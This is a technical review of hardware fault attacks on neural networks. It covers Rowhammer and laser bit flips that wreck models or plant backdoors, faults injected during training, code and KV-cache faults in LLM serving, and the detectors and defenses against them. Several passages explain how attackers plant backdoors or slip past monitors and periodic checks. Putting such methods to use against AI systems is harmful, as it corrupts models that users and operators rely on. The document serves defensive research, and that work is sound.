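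DeepDyve therefore failed at recovery, but an owner could easily have detected the attack by counting how often the model and the checker disagreed. The attack had corrupted both, and two ruined models rarely agree. A backdoor would be harder to detect this way, because the models would disagree mainly on inputs with the trigger, and those few cases would go unnoticed among the 9% that the system flags anyway.

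HammerDodger instead monitors the model's logits for signs of tampering, according to Northeastern University's *HammerDodger* page. The defense also keeps shuffling the order of the channels, so the bits an attacker has chosen don't stay in one place.

### Monitoring activations in hardware

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes counters inside the chip that runs the network. For each layer, the counters record statistics such as the share of activations close to zero and how often extreme values occur. A small classifier, trained on examples of clean and attacked models, compares these statistics with a profile of the intact model to detect tampering.

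Detection depends strongly on which bit of a 32-bit weight flips:

| Flipped bit | Detection accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Mantissa | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

Missing a mantissa flip usually matters little, because the flip does little damage. However, the detection rates in the table don't fit well with the paper's 91.3% detection accuracy for one random flip. Mantissa bits make up 23 of the 32 bits, so the rates in the table imply about 81% at best. The single-flip test may have used a different number format.

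False alarms are a bigger practical problem than with a hash. In the tests with one to eight random flips, the false alarm rate was between 2.9% and 4.2%. If these rates apply to each input separately, an intact model would trigger about 29 to 42 alarms per 1,000 inputs. The owner would have to wait for a run of alarms before acting, which would give the attacker time.

The monitor also detected at least 93.8% of attacks when attackers chose flips that disturbed the activation statistics as little as possible. But Rahaman and colleagues don't report a test against OneFlip, which would be difficult to detect. OneFlip changes a weight in the last layer, so all earlier activations stay unchanged, and even the logits barely change on ordinary images.

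The accuracy and hardware overhead figures also come from two different versions of the detector. The team measured accuracy with a large combination of classifiers running in software on a graphics card. They calculated the overhead for a much smaller network, with layers of 16, 8 and 4 units, which they designed to reproduce the large version's decisions. They don't report the smaller network's accuracy.

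### How do the detectors compare?

| Detector | What it checks | Attacks in the tests | Reported result | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 8-bit weights in every layer | Progressive bit search, including attackers who know about the check | 9.6 of 10 flips found in ResNet-18 | 1.8% for ResNet-18, 5.3% for ResNet-20 |
| HASHTAG | One to five layers | Progressive bit search | Every attack found, no false alarms | Under 1% |
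| NeuroPots | Weights leading out of honey neurons | Gradient-based bit searches | Almost every attack found | About 5% for ResNet-34 |
| DeepDyve | Answers, against a second model | Momentary faults | Up to 90% of the risk removed | About 10% |
| BARE-AI | Activation statistics | Random, gradient-based and sign flips | 91–98% detection for vision models, 74–95% for language models | About 10% |

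The results in the fourth column measure different things. RADAR's figure counts single flips, and one detected flip is enough for an alarm, so RADAR should miss far fewer than 4% of whole attacks. "Risk" in the DeepDyve row weights wrong answers by how dangerous they are, so misreading a "stop" sign as "yield" counts more than the reverse.

The times aren't directly comparable either, because Li and colleagues simulated a small eight-core processor, while Javaheripi and Koushanfar measured times on an embedded board. Yan and colleagues report higher figures for NeuroPots than those in the table, with 9.7% extra time on CIFAR-10 and a loss of 1.4% in accuracy.

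Most of these tests used image classifiers. The largest language model in the *BARE-AI* tests has about one billion parameters, and the detectors that read the weights were tried on much smaller networks. Hashing works the same way on a model of any size, but it takes longer on a larger one.

### Between two checks

An owner who checks the weights once a minute may use a corrupted model for almost a minute, which at 100 inputs per second means up to 6,000 answers. The next check will find a Rowhammer flip, but an attacker with a OneFlip backdoor may need only one triggered input before then. For important decisions, the owner could withhold each answer until the weights pass the next check.

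A periodic check can also miss a laser fault that corrupts a weight only as the chip fetches it, because the stored bit is still correct when the check reads it. RADAR reduces this risk by checking weights after they leave main memory, on their way into the calculation.

The reference needs protection too. RADAR and HASHTAG keep their secret values in memory on the processor chip, which Rowhammer can't reach. A random flip in a stored hash would cause a false alarm rather than hide an attack. An attacker who has taken over the whole machine, as in GPUBreach, can switch off the check or replace the reference.

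### Models that keep learning

The exact reference exists only while the parameters stay fixed, but some owners continue to train a deployed model on the data it receives. In Abumandour and colleagues' experiments with continued training, up to 40.1% of the 8-bit weights changed over 50 passes through the data. A check against the original hash would raise a false alarm after the first legitimate update.

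The training program could compute a new hash after each update, since the weights should not change between updates. It would have to verify the old hash before each update. Otherwise, a flip just before the update would be included in the new reference, and later checks would not detect it. With several updates a second, the program would run several full checks a second, and the 16 milliseconds each one takes would become a noticeable overhead.

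Monitoring a model's behaviour presents a similar problem. As the model learns, its normal activations move away from the stored profile, and its outputs differ more often from those of a checker network that imitates the old model. Rahaman and colleagues leave the effect of ordinary changes in the data to future work.

### Restoring the model

Once an exact check has found a fault, the owner can reload the file. Reloading may take too long for a car or a medical device, so several detectors attempt a quicker repair.

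RADAR sets every weight in a suspicious group to zero. Most weights are small, so this does less harm than leaving one huge wrong value in place. Ten flips had reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%, and zeroing brought it back to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights or 66.3% with groups of 128. (The abstract claims more than 69%, which none of the detailed results support.)

BARE-AI looks for weights that lie unusually far from their layer's average and resets them to that average. This raised one ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.1% to 67.4%, close to its original 69.8%. It helped language models much less. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 67.3% to 22% after 100 bit flips and recovered only to 27%.

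The repair also worked poorly against sign flips. A ResNet-18 whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 had fallen from 93.1% to 29.3% recovered only to 46.9%. If a layer's average is near zero, a weight flipped from 0.6 to −0.6 is about as far from the average as it was before. Rahaman and colleagues' filter then can't distinguish a flipped weight from an intact one of the same size, and may well reset both, although they describe large flipped weights as exactly the outliers it should catch.

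Reloading the model restores the exact parameter values but doesn't remove the attacker. Abumandour and colleagues attacked a program that loaded its model 16,500 times, and each time the weak pieces of memory they had prepared ended up in the intended positions. If the owner reloads the model on the same machine while the attacker's program is still running, the clean parameters may go back into the same weak memory cells.

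## Do defences against evasion and poisoning stop fault attacks?

Defences against evasion and poisoning mostly don't stop fault attacks. Evasion defences check the input or make the model less sensitive to it. Poisoning defences examine the training data or the finished model, and are applied before a memory fault occurs. A few of these defences hinder part of a fault attack, but to withstand bit flips, a model needs changes to its weights, the way memory stores them, or the range of values the network may compute.

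### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model during training and teach it to classify the altered inputs correctly. Any protection this gives also covers a small group of faults in the first layer's biases, because adding v to an input has the same effect as adding Wv to those biases, where W is the layer's weight matrix. If no v below a certain size changes the model's answer for an image, then no bias fault equal to Wv for such a v changes it either. But flipping a high bit of a bias usually changes it by far more than that limit allows, and most faults hit weights or later layers.

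The little direct evidence available suggests that adversarial training, a defence against evasion, can make networks less tolerant of faults. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, trained small networks on handwritten digits with and without adversarial training, then set a growing share of the weights to zero. The adversarially trained networks lost accuracy sooner, and the gap became clear once more than 20% of the weights were zero. With 40% at zero, their accuracy averaged 70%, with a standard deviation of 31 points over five runs, so some networks lost little accuracy while others lost much of it. Dangarikar and Merkel suspect that adversarial training produces a decision boundary that faults easily push back towards the data. Setting many weights to zero is very different from a Rowhammer attack, which changes a few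 weights and may make them enormous.

Defences against evasion may also give some protection against fault attacks. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured how much a network's loss on altered inputs rises when its weights change. The loss tended to be flatter, rising less, in networks that resisted evasion better. However, flatness describes the loss near the trained weights, and flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸.

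Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, tested several flattening methods against bit flips. Their own method adds a penalty for curvature to the training loss. It measures curvature using the Hessian H, a table of the loss's second derivatives. The sum of the table's diagonal, called the trace, is the total curvature across all parameters. Computing the whole table would take too long, so they estimate the trace by drawing a random list v of 1s and −1s and computing vᵀHv. For example, if H has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), its trace is 3 + 2 = 5. Here v = (1, 1) gives 7 and v = (1, −1) gives 3, which average to 5.

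The table shows results for a digit classifier with 21,840 32-bit parameters. As in Hong and colleagues' work, a parameter counts as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits can remove more than 10% of the accuracy.

| Training method | Accuracy | Estimated curvature | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% | 124 | 48.3% |
| AdaHessian | 98.9% | 127 | 47.7% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 97.2% | 134 | 48.6% |
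| HERO | 98.3% | Not given | 47.0% |
| Hessian-aware training | 98.7% | 87 | 38.8% |

Pranto and colleagues conclude that the existing methods don't protect against bit flips. But by their own estimates, AdaHessian and sharpness-aware minimization hadn't made this network any flatter, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether flatness helps. The one method that did lower the curvature also reduced the number of vulnerable parameters by about a fifth, which still left an attacker 8,482 to choose from. Pranto and colleagues also report that attacks that flip several chosen bits needed two to three times as many flips against their networks.

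An attacker can also use faults to remove the protection against evasion. *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* (2021) describes a search that computes two gradients for each bit, one for the model's robustness to altered inputs and one for its loss. The search uses both to choose flips that lower robustness while preserving accuracy on clean images, so the model looks normal until someone submits an altered input.

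### Filters and scans

An input filter checks inputs for signs of tampering. It can't detect a fault that ruins the model or makes it misclassify one particular photograph, because the inputs in these attacks are unaltered.

Backdoors are different because the attacker still has to submit an input containing the trigger. Li and colleagues, who designed OneFlip, concede that filtering inputs at inference could hinder their attack. They suggest that an attacker could borrow less visible triggers from research on poisoning, but they didn't test this. Borrowing them may be harder than they suggest, because a poisoner can choose almost any trigger and train the model to respond to it, while the OneFlip trigger has to suit one existing unit.

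Data screening can't find a memory fault, because the training data are clean. A backdoor scan of the finished model can't find one either if the owner runs the scan only before deployment.

Neural Cleanse, a well-known backdoor scan, uses gradient descent to look for the smallest trigger for each class that makes the network assign images to that class. A class that needs a much smaller trigger than the others is suspicious. If nine classes each need changes to about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, somebody may have planted a backdoor for the tenth.

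The owner could repeat such a scan on the weights in memory. Li and colleagues accept this but point out that an attacker can flip the bit between two scans, and that frequent scans use processor time and memory bandwidth. They didn't run Neural Cleanse on a model with the flipped bit, so we don't know whether it would detect the change. The owner can look for a memory fault more directly by comparing the weights with a clean copy.

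### Retraining against OneFlip

Owners of poisoned models often try to remove a backdoor by training the model further on clean data. After a memory fault, retraining is unnecessary because reloading the model file restores the exact weights. But retraining before an attack can disrupt it, because the attacker planned it using the old weights.

Li and colleagues retrained their four networks for five epochs and then attacked them with the old triggers. They assumed the attacker would respond by also trying the chosen weight's six other exponent bits, all except the top one. To see why this can work, take a weight of 0.5, whose exponent bits are 01111110. Flipping the last bit doubles the weight to 1. If retraining moves the weight to 0.499, the exponent becomes 01111101. The planned flip now halves the weight, but flipping the bit next to it gives 1.996.

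| Data | Clean accuracy, before and after retraining | Average attack success rate after retraining | Best attack success rate after retraining | Success rate of the trigger alone, without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5%, 86.5% | 13.3% | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| German traffic signs | 90.9%, 90.8% | 5.2% | 99.1% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.0%, 75.3% | 1.4% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet | 81.1%, 79.6% | 2.2% | 98.9% | 0.7% |

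The average covers all combinations of weight and trigger that Li and colleagues tried. For three of the four datasets, it is about what the trigger achieves without a fault. They take the average as evidence that retraining makes a typical attempt nearly useless, but it is hard to interpret. OneFlip chooses weights in which only one of the seven lower exponent bits is 0, so flipping any of the other six makes the weight smaller. If the average covers mainly those six flips, it would be low even if retraining had changed nothing. When retraining moves a weight from 0.75 to 0.76, the exponent stays the same, so the original flip should still work. Li and colleagues don't report that flip's success rate separately.

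The best combination still succeeded at least 98.9% of the time. The triggers survived because retraining barely changed how strongly they activate their units, except on ImageNet, where the change was larger. However, the attacker has to find a working combination and can't test candidates on a private copy without knowing the new weights. Each attempt would mean flipping a bit in the victim's memory and submitting an image to check the result. Each new bit also needs a flippable cell in a new position. Li and colleagues don't address this requirement when they argue that the bits are easy to reach because they are next to each other.

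### Binary and clustered weights

Defences against evasion and poisoning do little to stop fault attacks, so researchers have tried to make the weights less sensitive to bit flips. In 8-bit format, flipping the top bit always moves a weight by 128 steps. If a typical weight is 10 steps from zero, the flip changes it by about 13 times its size. Piecewise clustering adds a penalty during training that gathers each layer's weights into a positive and a negative group, with few in between. If the groups lie around 64 and −64 steps, the same flip changes a typical weight by only twice its size. Binarization allows each weight only two values, such as 0.1 and −0.1, so a flip can only change one value to the other.

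He, Rakin and colleagues proposed both methods in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (2020). With their defence, an attacker using progressive bit search needed 19.3 times as many flips to ruin a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 480 times as many for a VGG-11. According to Abumandour and colleagues, binary weights raised the average for the ResNet-20 from 28 flips to 541.

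Attacks with other aims or other search methods did better:

- *T-BFA* (2020) describes an attack that redirects chosen images or classes. Its success rate stayed above 97% with about twice as many flips against clustered weights and five times as many against binary ones. That was still only tens of flips or fewer.
- *ZeBRA* (2021) presents an attack that needs no real images. Against a clustered ResNet-20, it did better than progressive bit search.
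- *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) found that clustering raised the number of flips for every attack it tested. Targeted Bit Trojan suffered most, and its success rate on CIFAR-10 was only 52.3%.

Deep Neural Lesion took 90% of the accuracy from a binary ResNet-18 with five sign flips, an even sharper contrast with the 541. The networks differ, so the two numbers don't contradict each other, but the larger one clearly doesn't hold for binary weights in general.

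Tol and colleagues found binarization effective against their Rowhammer backdoor for a different reason. Their attack can flip one bit per page of memory, and a binary network occupies far fewer pages. This protection depends on how sparse the flippable cells are, and they warn that it may fail against faults without that constraint. Clustering, which leaves the network as large as before, didn't stop the attack.

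Both methods reduce accuracy. Clustering lowered one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.16% to 91.01%, and Yan and colleagues cite a loss of about 4.1% for binarization. Binarization also leaves some parameters unprotected. Abumandour and colleagues point out that storing the small high-precision groups in one bit would lower accuracy too much, so designers keep them at high precision. CoarseHammer attacks these groups.

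### Training with faults

Adversarial training has a counterpart for faults, in which developers flip bits during training so that the model learns to tolerate them. In early work on deliberately chosen flips, one group found that this didn't help and turned to binarization, while another reported that it worked.

*Aegis* (2023) adds classifiers to a network's inner layers without retraining the original weights. Each added classifier can produce the final answer, so an input can exit before passing through every layer. The network chooses the exit layer partly at random, so corrupting a late layer doesn't affect inputs that exit earlier. To train the added classifiers, the defender uses gradients to find vulnerable bits, flips them in a copy of the model, and uses the copy's damaged outputs alongside normal ones.

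### Storing weights differently

Another option is to change the values stored in memory. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) multiplies the weights by a constant before storing them and divides by it after reading them. Suppose the constant is 16, so a weight of 0.05 is stored as 0.8. If a fault adds 2 to the stored number, the recovered weight is 2.8 / 16 = 0.175. Without scaling, it would be 2.05.

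With one bit in 1,000 flipped at random, choosing the best constant improved the accuracy of ImageNet models by about 42 points on average. The method needs only two operations, which take little compute. It would probably help much less with the quantized models in most attack papers, because their format already scales each layer so that its largest weight uses the full range. Progressive bit search ruined the accuracy of a ResNet-18 quantized this way with 13 flips.

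*Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations* (2024) instead proposes passing each weight through a function that suppresses large values as the program reads it. A function that levels off at 1 would turn a corrupted weight of 3,277 into 1. Developers have to train or fine-tune the model with the function in place. The function would not suppress a sign flip from 0.5 to −0.5, because neither value is large.

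A defender can also scramble the order of a weight's bits. Yan and colleagues describe RREC, which rotates the bits by random amounts, so an attacker who aims at the top bit may hit one that changes the weight by only 4 or 8 steps. In the published figures they collected, an attacker needed about 15 times as many rounds against RREC, which added 5.8% to the running time. Defenders can also store error-correcting codes inside the weights, but Abumandour and colleagues note that one such design, in-place ECC, leaves the 32-bit biases unprotected.

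### Moving the weights

ObfusBFA, the defence that Yan and colleagues propose, changes where the weights are stored without changing their values. Each time the model loads, the program inserts a random number of dummy units, whose weights are all zero, and dummy layers that pass their input on unchanged. These additions move the real weights to new addresses but don't affect the model's outputs. A bit flip aimed at an important weight then hits whatever is now stored at its old address.

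Ten flips that had cut a ResNet-50 from 75.8% to 0.1% on ImageNet did no measurable harm with ObfusBFA. A ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.4% to 82.5% instead of 11.5%. The defence added 6.6% to the ResNet-20's running time. Yan and colleagues also compared defences against two targeted attacks on a ResNet-32, where TA-LBF is an attack that redirects single images:

| Defence | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Success rate of Targeted Bit Trojan | Success rate of TA-LBF |
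|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.8% | 100% |
| Binary weights | −2.26 | 94.8% | 100% |
| Binary weights and activations | −1.71 | 74.5% | 100% |
| Aegis | −1.26 | 19.9% | 6.3% |
| ObfusBFA | +0.01 | 8.1% | 1.9% |

Targeted Bit Trojan did better against binary weights than against no defence, so the rows may come from different set-ups. The gap between the binary networks and the last two defences is too wide for different set-ups to explain.

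Yan and colleagues also tested attackers who know the method but not the random numbers. These attackers flipped every bit within up to 11 positions either side of each planned target. The ResNet-20 kept at least 76.1% accuracy, and the highest success rate of any targeted attack was 22.9%. This test was mild because a single dummy unit can shift the following weights by hundreds of bytes, so searching 11 positions either side was unlikely to find them.

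ObfusBFA assumes that misplaced flips are harmless. This is reasonable for quantized weights, which the tested attacks were designed to target, but doubtful for 32-bit floating-point weights. The dummy units shift weights in memory by a whole number of positions, so a flip aimed at one weight's top exponent bit lands on another weight's top exponent bit. Hong and colleagues found that flipping this bit does serious damage in nearly half of all parameters.

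Abumandour and colleagues argue that ObfusBFA wouldn't stop CoarseHammer either, because CoarseHammer accepts any flip in its target groups. They didn't test this, and the defence might still interfere with the attack. CoarseHammer predicts where the target groups will be by loading a dummy model with the same layer sizes as the victim, and ObfusBFA randomly changes the victim's layer sizes.

ObfusBFA applies the same idea to code by inserting instructions that do nothing, which shifts the vulnerable jumps in a library or compiled model. In Yan and colleagues' tests, this restored full accuracy. When attackers in these tests flipped bits over a wider range, they caused more crashes and timeouts but no loss of accuracy. The largest slowdown was about 5%.

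### Limits on activations

Capping activations worked well in Hong and colleagues' 32-bit AlexNet. Abumandour and colleagues tried the same kind of defence, called Ranger, on six quantized networks. Ranger records the largest output of each activation layer on a fifth of the training images and clips anything above that. It didn't change the success rate of the CoarseHammer attack on any of the six networks.

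Quantized networks already clip their activations to a fixed range, and in 91% of the activation layers Ranger's limits were the two ends of that range. In those layers, Ranger does not correct a bias flip that pushes a whole channel to one end. Capping activations has more effect in a 32-bit network, where a flip can produce values far outside the normal range.

Stricter limits helped on one of six networks. When Abumandour and colleagues set separate limits for each channel and applied them after every operation, the attack's success rate on ResNet50 fell from 89.8% to 66.5%. On the other five networks, it stayed between 96.8% and 100%.

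A cap on activations might do more against OneFlip, whose trigger has to drive one unit far above its usual output. Li and colleagues didn't test a cap. An attacker who knew the cap could look for a weight that needs less activation, but would have fewer weights to choose from.

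## Which attacks fall between the three categories?

An attacker can corrupt a network's parameters while leaving the training data intact, or cause hardware errors without tampering with the parameters. Three questions help to classify such attacks: what does the attacker alter, when, and does the change take effect through training? The last question matters because a brief disturbance during training can alter the parameters that the developer then saves.

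| Attack | What the attacker alters | When | Does it pass through learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An input | Inference | No |
| Poisoning | Training data | Before or during training | Yes |
| Parameter fault | Parameters in memory | After training | No |
| Fault during training | Activations | During training | Yes |
| File editing | Parameters on disk | After training, before loading | No |
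| Code fault | Program instructions | Inference | No |
| Cache fault | Stored results for text already processed | Inference | No |

The distinction in the last column is less clear when an owner keeps training a deployed model. Abumandour and colleagues flipped bits in models that were still learning. Each flip began as an ordinary parameter fault, but the next round of training started from the damaged values, and an owner who saved the resulting model would have saved the damage too.

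### Faults during training

In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor by disturbing the training computation without changing the images or labels. They used an effect from the 2018 laser experiment, in which a skipped instruction forces a ReLU unit to output zero. The attacker picks a hidden layer and a target class, such as the digit 8, then forces some or all of that layer's units to output zero while the training program processes certain images of an 8.

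If the attacker zeroes the whole layer, the next layer's sums equal its biases, so the network gives the same output for every faulted image. These images still have the label 8, so training pushes that output towards 8. The trained network then tends to classify an input as 8 whenever this layer outputs only zeros. The attacker can trigger this without further faults by using an input that makes the same units output zero.

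If the attacker faulted the first hidden layer, that input x has to satisfy one condition for each faulted unit:

w · x + b ≤ 0

Here w and b are the unit's weights and bias. Many inputs qualify, so the attacker can look for one that resembles a harmless picture. Breier's team started from simple icons and let each pixel's value change by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left the icons recognisable but noisy. The attacker must know the weights of the faulted units, but not the rest of the network.

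The team simulated the faults in a small network for handwritten digits, applying them to half of the training images in the target class. With as few as 25 faulted units, the network classified between 60% and 100% of the crafted inputs as the target class. Its accuracy on ordinary digits stayed between 96.9% and 98%, compared with about 97.3% for an intact network. In a small convolutional network, all 12 crafted inputs worked after faults in two of the five filters. With three or more faulted filters, no input could satisfy all the conditions at once.

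In *DeepBaR*, Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues (2024) extended the method to large image classifiers. They simulated faults while fine-tuning networks already trained on ImageNet, zeroing an entire layer for 90% of the target class's images. For deeper layers, the conditions on the input are too complicated to solve directly, so they used gradient descent to alter each image, pushing the layer's outputs towards zero while keeping the image close to the original. The table shows how many of about 3,000 altered images the networks assigned to the target class, averaged over three target classes.

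| Network | Epochs of faulted training | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1 | 6.9% | 46.0% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 7.2% | 46.4% | 70.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 13.9% | 77.9% | 97.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1 | Not tested | Not tested | 3.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 | Not tested | Not tested | 88.9% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. The DenseNet result is weaker than it looks because the network's probability for the target class never exceeded 10%.

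The fault also adds less than these success rates suggest. In the paper's comparison, an ordinary evasion attack on the same three networks succeeded 99.2% to 99.3% of the time without a fault. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues claim that their method changes the picture less visibly and needs at least five times fewer queries.

The attack would also be very hard to carry out. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, and a late convolutional layer in VGG-19 produces about 100,000 numbers per image. If each skipped instruction zeroes one of these numbers, a single epoch takes about 115 million well-timed faults. The laser experiment disturbed a microcontroller, whereas developers train networks of this size on graphics cards that process many images at once.

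Rowhammer might need fewer faults. In *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory* (2022), Cai, Zhang and Yao modelled bit flips in feature maps, the activations that a convolutional layer writes to memory. In each batch of 64 training images, they flipped one exponent bit per channel for one image of the target class. They avoided the highest exponent bits, because flipping one would have disrupted training, and the lowest, because the change would have been too small for the network to learn.

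The training images contain no trigger, so the attacker still has to find one after training. Cai and colleagues chose a patch covering about 1% of the picture, in the area that feeds the corrupted activations. For each pixel in the patch, one at a time, they queried the model with a black and a white version and kept whichever raised the target class's score. Across five combinations of network and dataset, the finished patch worked on an average of 99.98% of images, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points. A patch computed the same way for an intact network worked less than 25% of the time, so the faults clearly made a difference here.

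The attack worked on VGG16 with faults in only 10% of the batches, but with 64 channels and ten epochs on CIFAR-10, that still takes about 50,000 flips. Cai and colleagues checked that the flips could fall at different positions within memory pages, as they would have to with real weak cells. They did not show that an attacker can hammer a feature map in the short time it stays in memory. Their attacker also has no prior knowledge of the training data, yet must flip bits in the activations of images with one particular label.

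If someone did carry out such an attack, the usual checks would miss it. The training data would be clean, and the parameters in memory would match the saved file because the file would already contain the backdoor. The attacker would use fault injection, but the result would be the same as after poisoning, and reloading the model wouldn't remove the backdoor.

The developer can still test the finished network. Breier and colleagues suggest crafting fooling inputs as the attacker would and checking whether the network confidently assigns many of them to one class. Intact networks usually classified such inputs with less than 10% confidence. But to craft them, the developer would have to guess which layer and units the attacker had faulted. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues retrained one backdoored VGG-19 on ordinary photographs and 1,000 fooling images, which reduced the attack's success rate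 to about 5%.

### Editing the model file

An attacker who can write to a model's file can change its parameters without a hardware error. In the one-parameter classifier, they can change b from 0 to −2 in the file. The model then computes f(x; θ + δ) with the same δ as after the memory fault, and gives the same wrong answers.

The attacker can set any parameter to any value, as they could after taking over the host. Cai and colleagues note that attacks of this kind depend on users getting their models from untrusted sources. An insider with access to the developer's storage could make the same changes.

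File editing also changes which defences work. As with poisoning, the saved file is wrong, so the user needs a reference from before the edit, such as a hash the developer published separately. File editing is therefore an attack on parameters but not a fault injection attack, and it doesn't involve training unless someone trains the edited model further.

### Faults in the program

An attacker can also leave x and θ alone and change f, the program that carries out the calculation.

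Li, Wang and colleagues did this with an attack called FrameFlip, described in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (2024). It targets OpenBLAS, the math library in which Yan's team later reversed conditional jumps. In the machine code of common desktop processors, "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by one bit. Flipping that bit makes the program take the wrong branch every time it reaches that point.

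The team tested each branch in the library's matrix multiplication function to find those that ruined accuracy without causing a crash or a warning. They then used Rowhammer to flip a bit in main memory. One flip reduced the accuracy of three ImageNet classifiers from 71.6–76.2% to 0.00%, and that of three traffic-sign classifiers from 92–95% to about 1%. The attacker needs to know which library the victim uses but nothing about the model. Many of the same branches worked on all ten combinations of network and dataset, because every network multiplies matrices.

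A code fault affects every input, as a parameter fault can, but it also affects every model that uses the same copy of the library. It can also last longer, because the operating system keeps a copy of the library in memory and shares it with each program that loads it. The fault remains until the computer restarts, even if the owner reloads the model.

Some code faults slow a model down without changing its output. In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked software that compiles parts of a language model's computation while the model runs. For each step, code on the main processor selects a compiled piece and sends it to the graphics card. Flipping one bit in this code can make the system fall back on a valid but much slower method. In Rowhammer attacks on four models, requests took 97 to 125 times as long and produced the same text. Other bit flips caused the models to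 produce gibberish.

The slowdown fits none of the three categories as this report defines them, because x, θ and the answer all stay the same. Someone who monitors only the model's answers would miss it, but timing its responses would reveal it immediately.

*Deep-TROJ* (2024) describes a case between code and parameters. The attacker flips a bit in the page table, so the program reads the wrong block of weights while the right ones remain intact elsewhere in memory. This has the effect of a parameter fault that can replace many weights at once. A check that reads the weights through the same page table should detect the swap.

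### Faults in cached text

In each attention layer, a language model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token it reads. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to set how much each earlier value counts. The lists for earlier tokens don't change, so the software that runs the model keeps them in a cache instead of computing them again.

Many requests to the same service begin with identical text, such as the operator's standing instructions. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, stores the keys and values for that text once and reuses them for every request that starts with it. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) studies what happens when a bit flips in this shared copy.

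The input x consists of the shared opening p and the rest of the request, u. The cache c depends on p and θ, and the model computes its answer from u, c and θ. If a fault changes c to c + δ, then δ enters the calculation for every u that follows p, but not for requests with a different opening. A cache fault can therefore affect every request that shares the opening, whereas an evasion attack affects one input and a parameter fault can affect all of them. The opening may be shared by a few requests, or by nearly all of them if the operator puts the same instructions before every question.

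The experiments match this account. Yamamoto and Matsuura used software to flip single bits in the cached values of the language model Qwen3-8B. Depending on the bit's position in the 16-bit number, one flip changed the answers to between 20% and 92% of the requests that shared the opening:

| Flipped bit | Requests with a changed answer | Trials that ended in gibberish, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
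| Lowest mantissa bit | 19.8% | 0 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 42.7% | 0 |
| Sign bit | 45.9% | 0 |
| Top exponent bit | 91.9% | 127 |

In another 120 trials, requests with two different openings ran side by side. The answers to requests with the intact opening never changed. Over 100 further requests through a corrupted cache, the share of changed answers stayed about the same throughout, because normal operation doesn't rewrite the stored numbers.

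The team counted any difference from the original text as a change, even if the new answer was no worse. In one example, the only highlighted change was "Helium" becoming "Oxygen" in a list of possible names for an atom. The team didn't measure how often the changes made an answer wrong, so the percentages describe how widely the fault changed the output more than how much harm it did.

Yamamoto and Matsuura contrast this selective effect with faults in weights, which they say affect every answer uniformly. That is true when the faults wreck the model, but not of all parameter faults, since OneFlip leaves nearly all ordinary answers unchanged. The difference is that a request's exact opening text determines whether a cache fault affects it, and the attacker doesn't have to search for a suitable weight to get this selectivity.

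The attack as a whole remains hypothetical. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite *CacheTrap*, an earlier attack that used Rowhammer on the temporary cache of a single request, but nobody has shown that an attacker can hit a chosen block of the shared cache.

Checking the weights would not reveal a cache fault, but Yamamoto and Matsuura added a check to vLLM that can. The program hashes each cache block when it fills it and again before each reuse. If the hashes differ, it discards the block and recomputes it from the intact weights. The check caught all 120 injected bit flips with no false alarms. It caused no measurable slowdown when the program handled one request at a time on a machine whose processor and graphics chip share memory. With a separate graphics card, the program would have to copy about 2.25 MiB to the main processor for each block it checks, so the check would take longer.

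### What do the official texts cover?

NIST's taxonomy mainly covers attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds. Its March 2025 edition, apparently still the current one, classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In it, Vassilev and colleagues define model poisoning as an attempt to "directly modify the trained ML model" and insert malicious behaviour. Taken literally, this definition covers both editing a model file and creating a backdoor by flipping bits. But the taxonomy leaves attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity, so it covers hardware faults only by implication, if at all.

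MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, has an entry called "Manipulate AI Model", which includes changing a model's weights directly. The entry clearly covers editing a model's weight file, and it also covers a Rowhammer bit flip if the method of changing the weights doesn't matter. The catalogue also mentions hardware as part of the supply chain, but a supply chain compromise is different from an attacker disturbing memory while a model runs.

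Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to "alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". A Rowhammer attack fits this general rule. The article then lists attacks that developers must address where appropriate:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates "pre-trained components used in training"
- adversarial examples or model evasion
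- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

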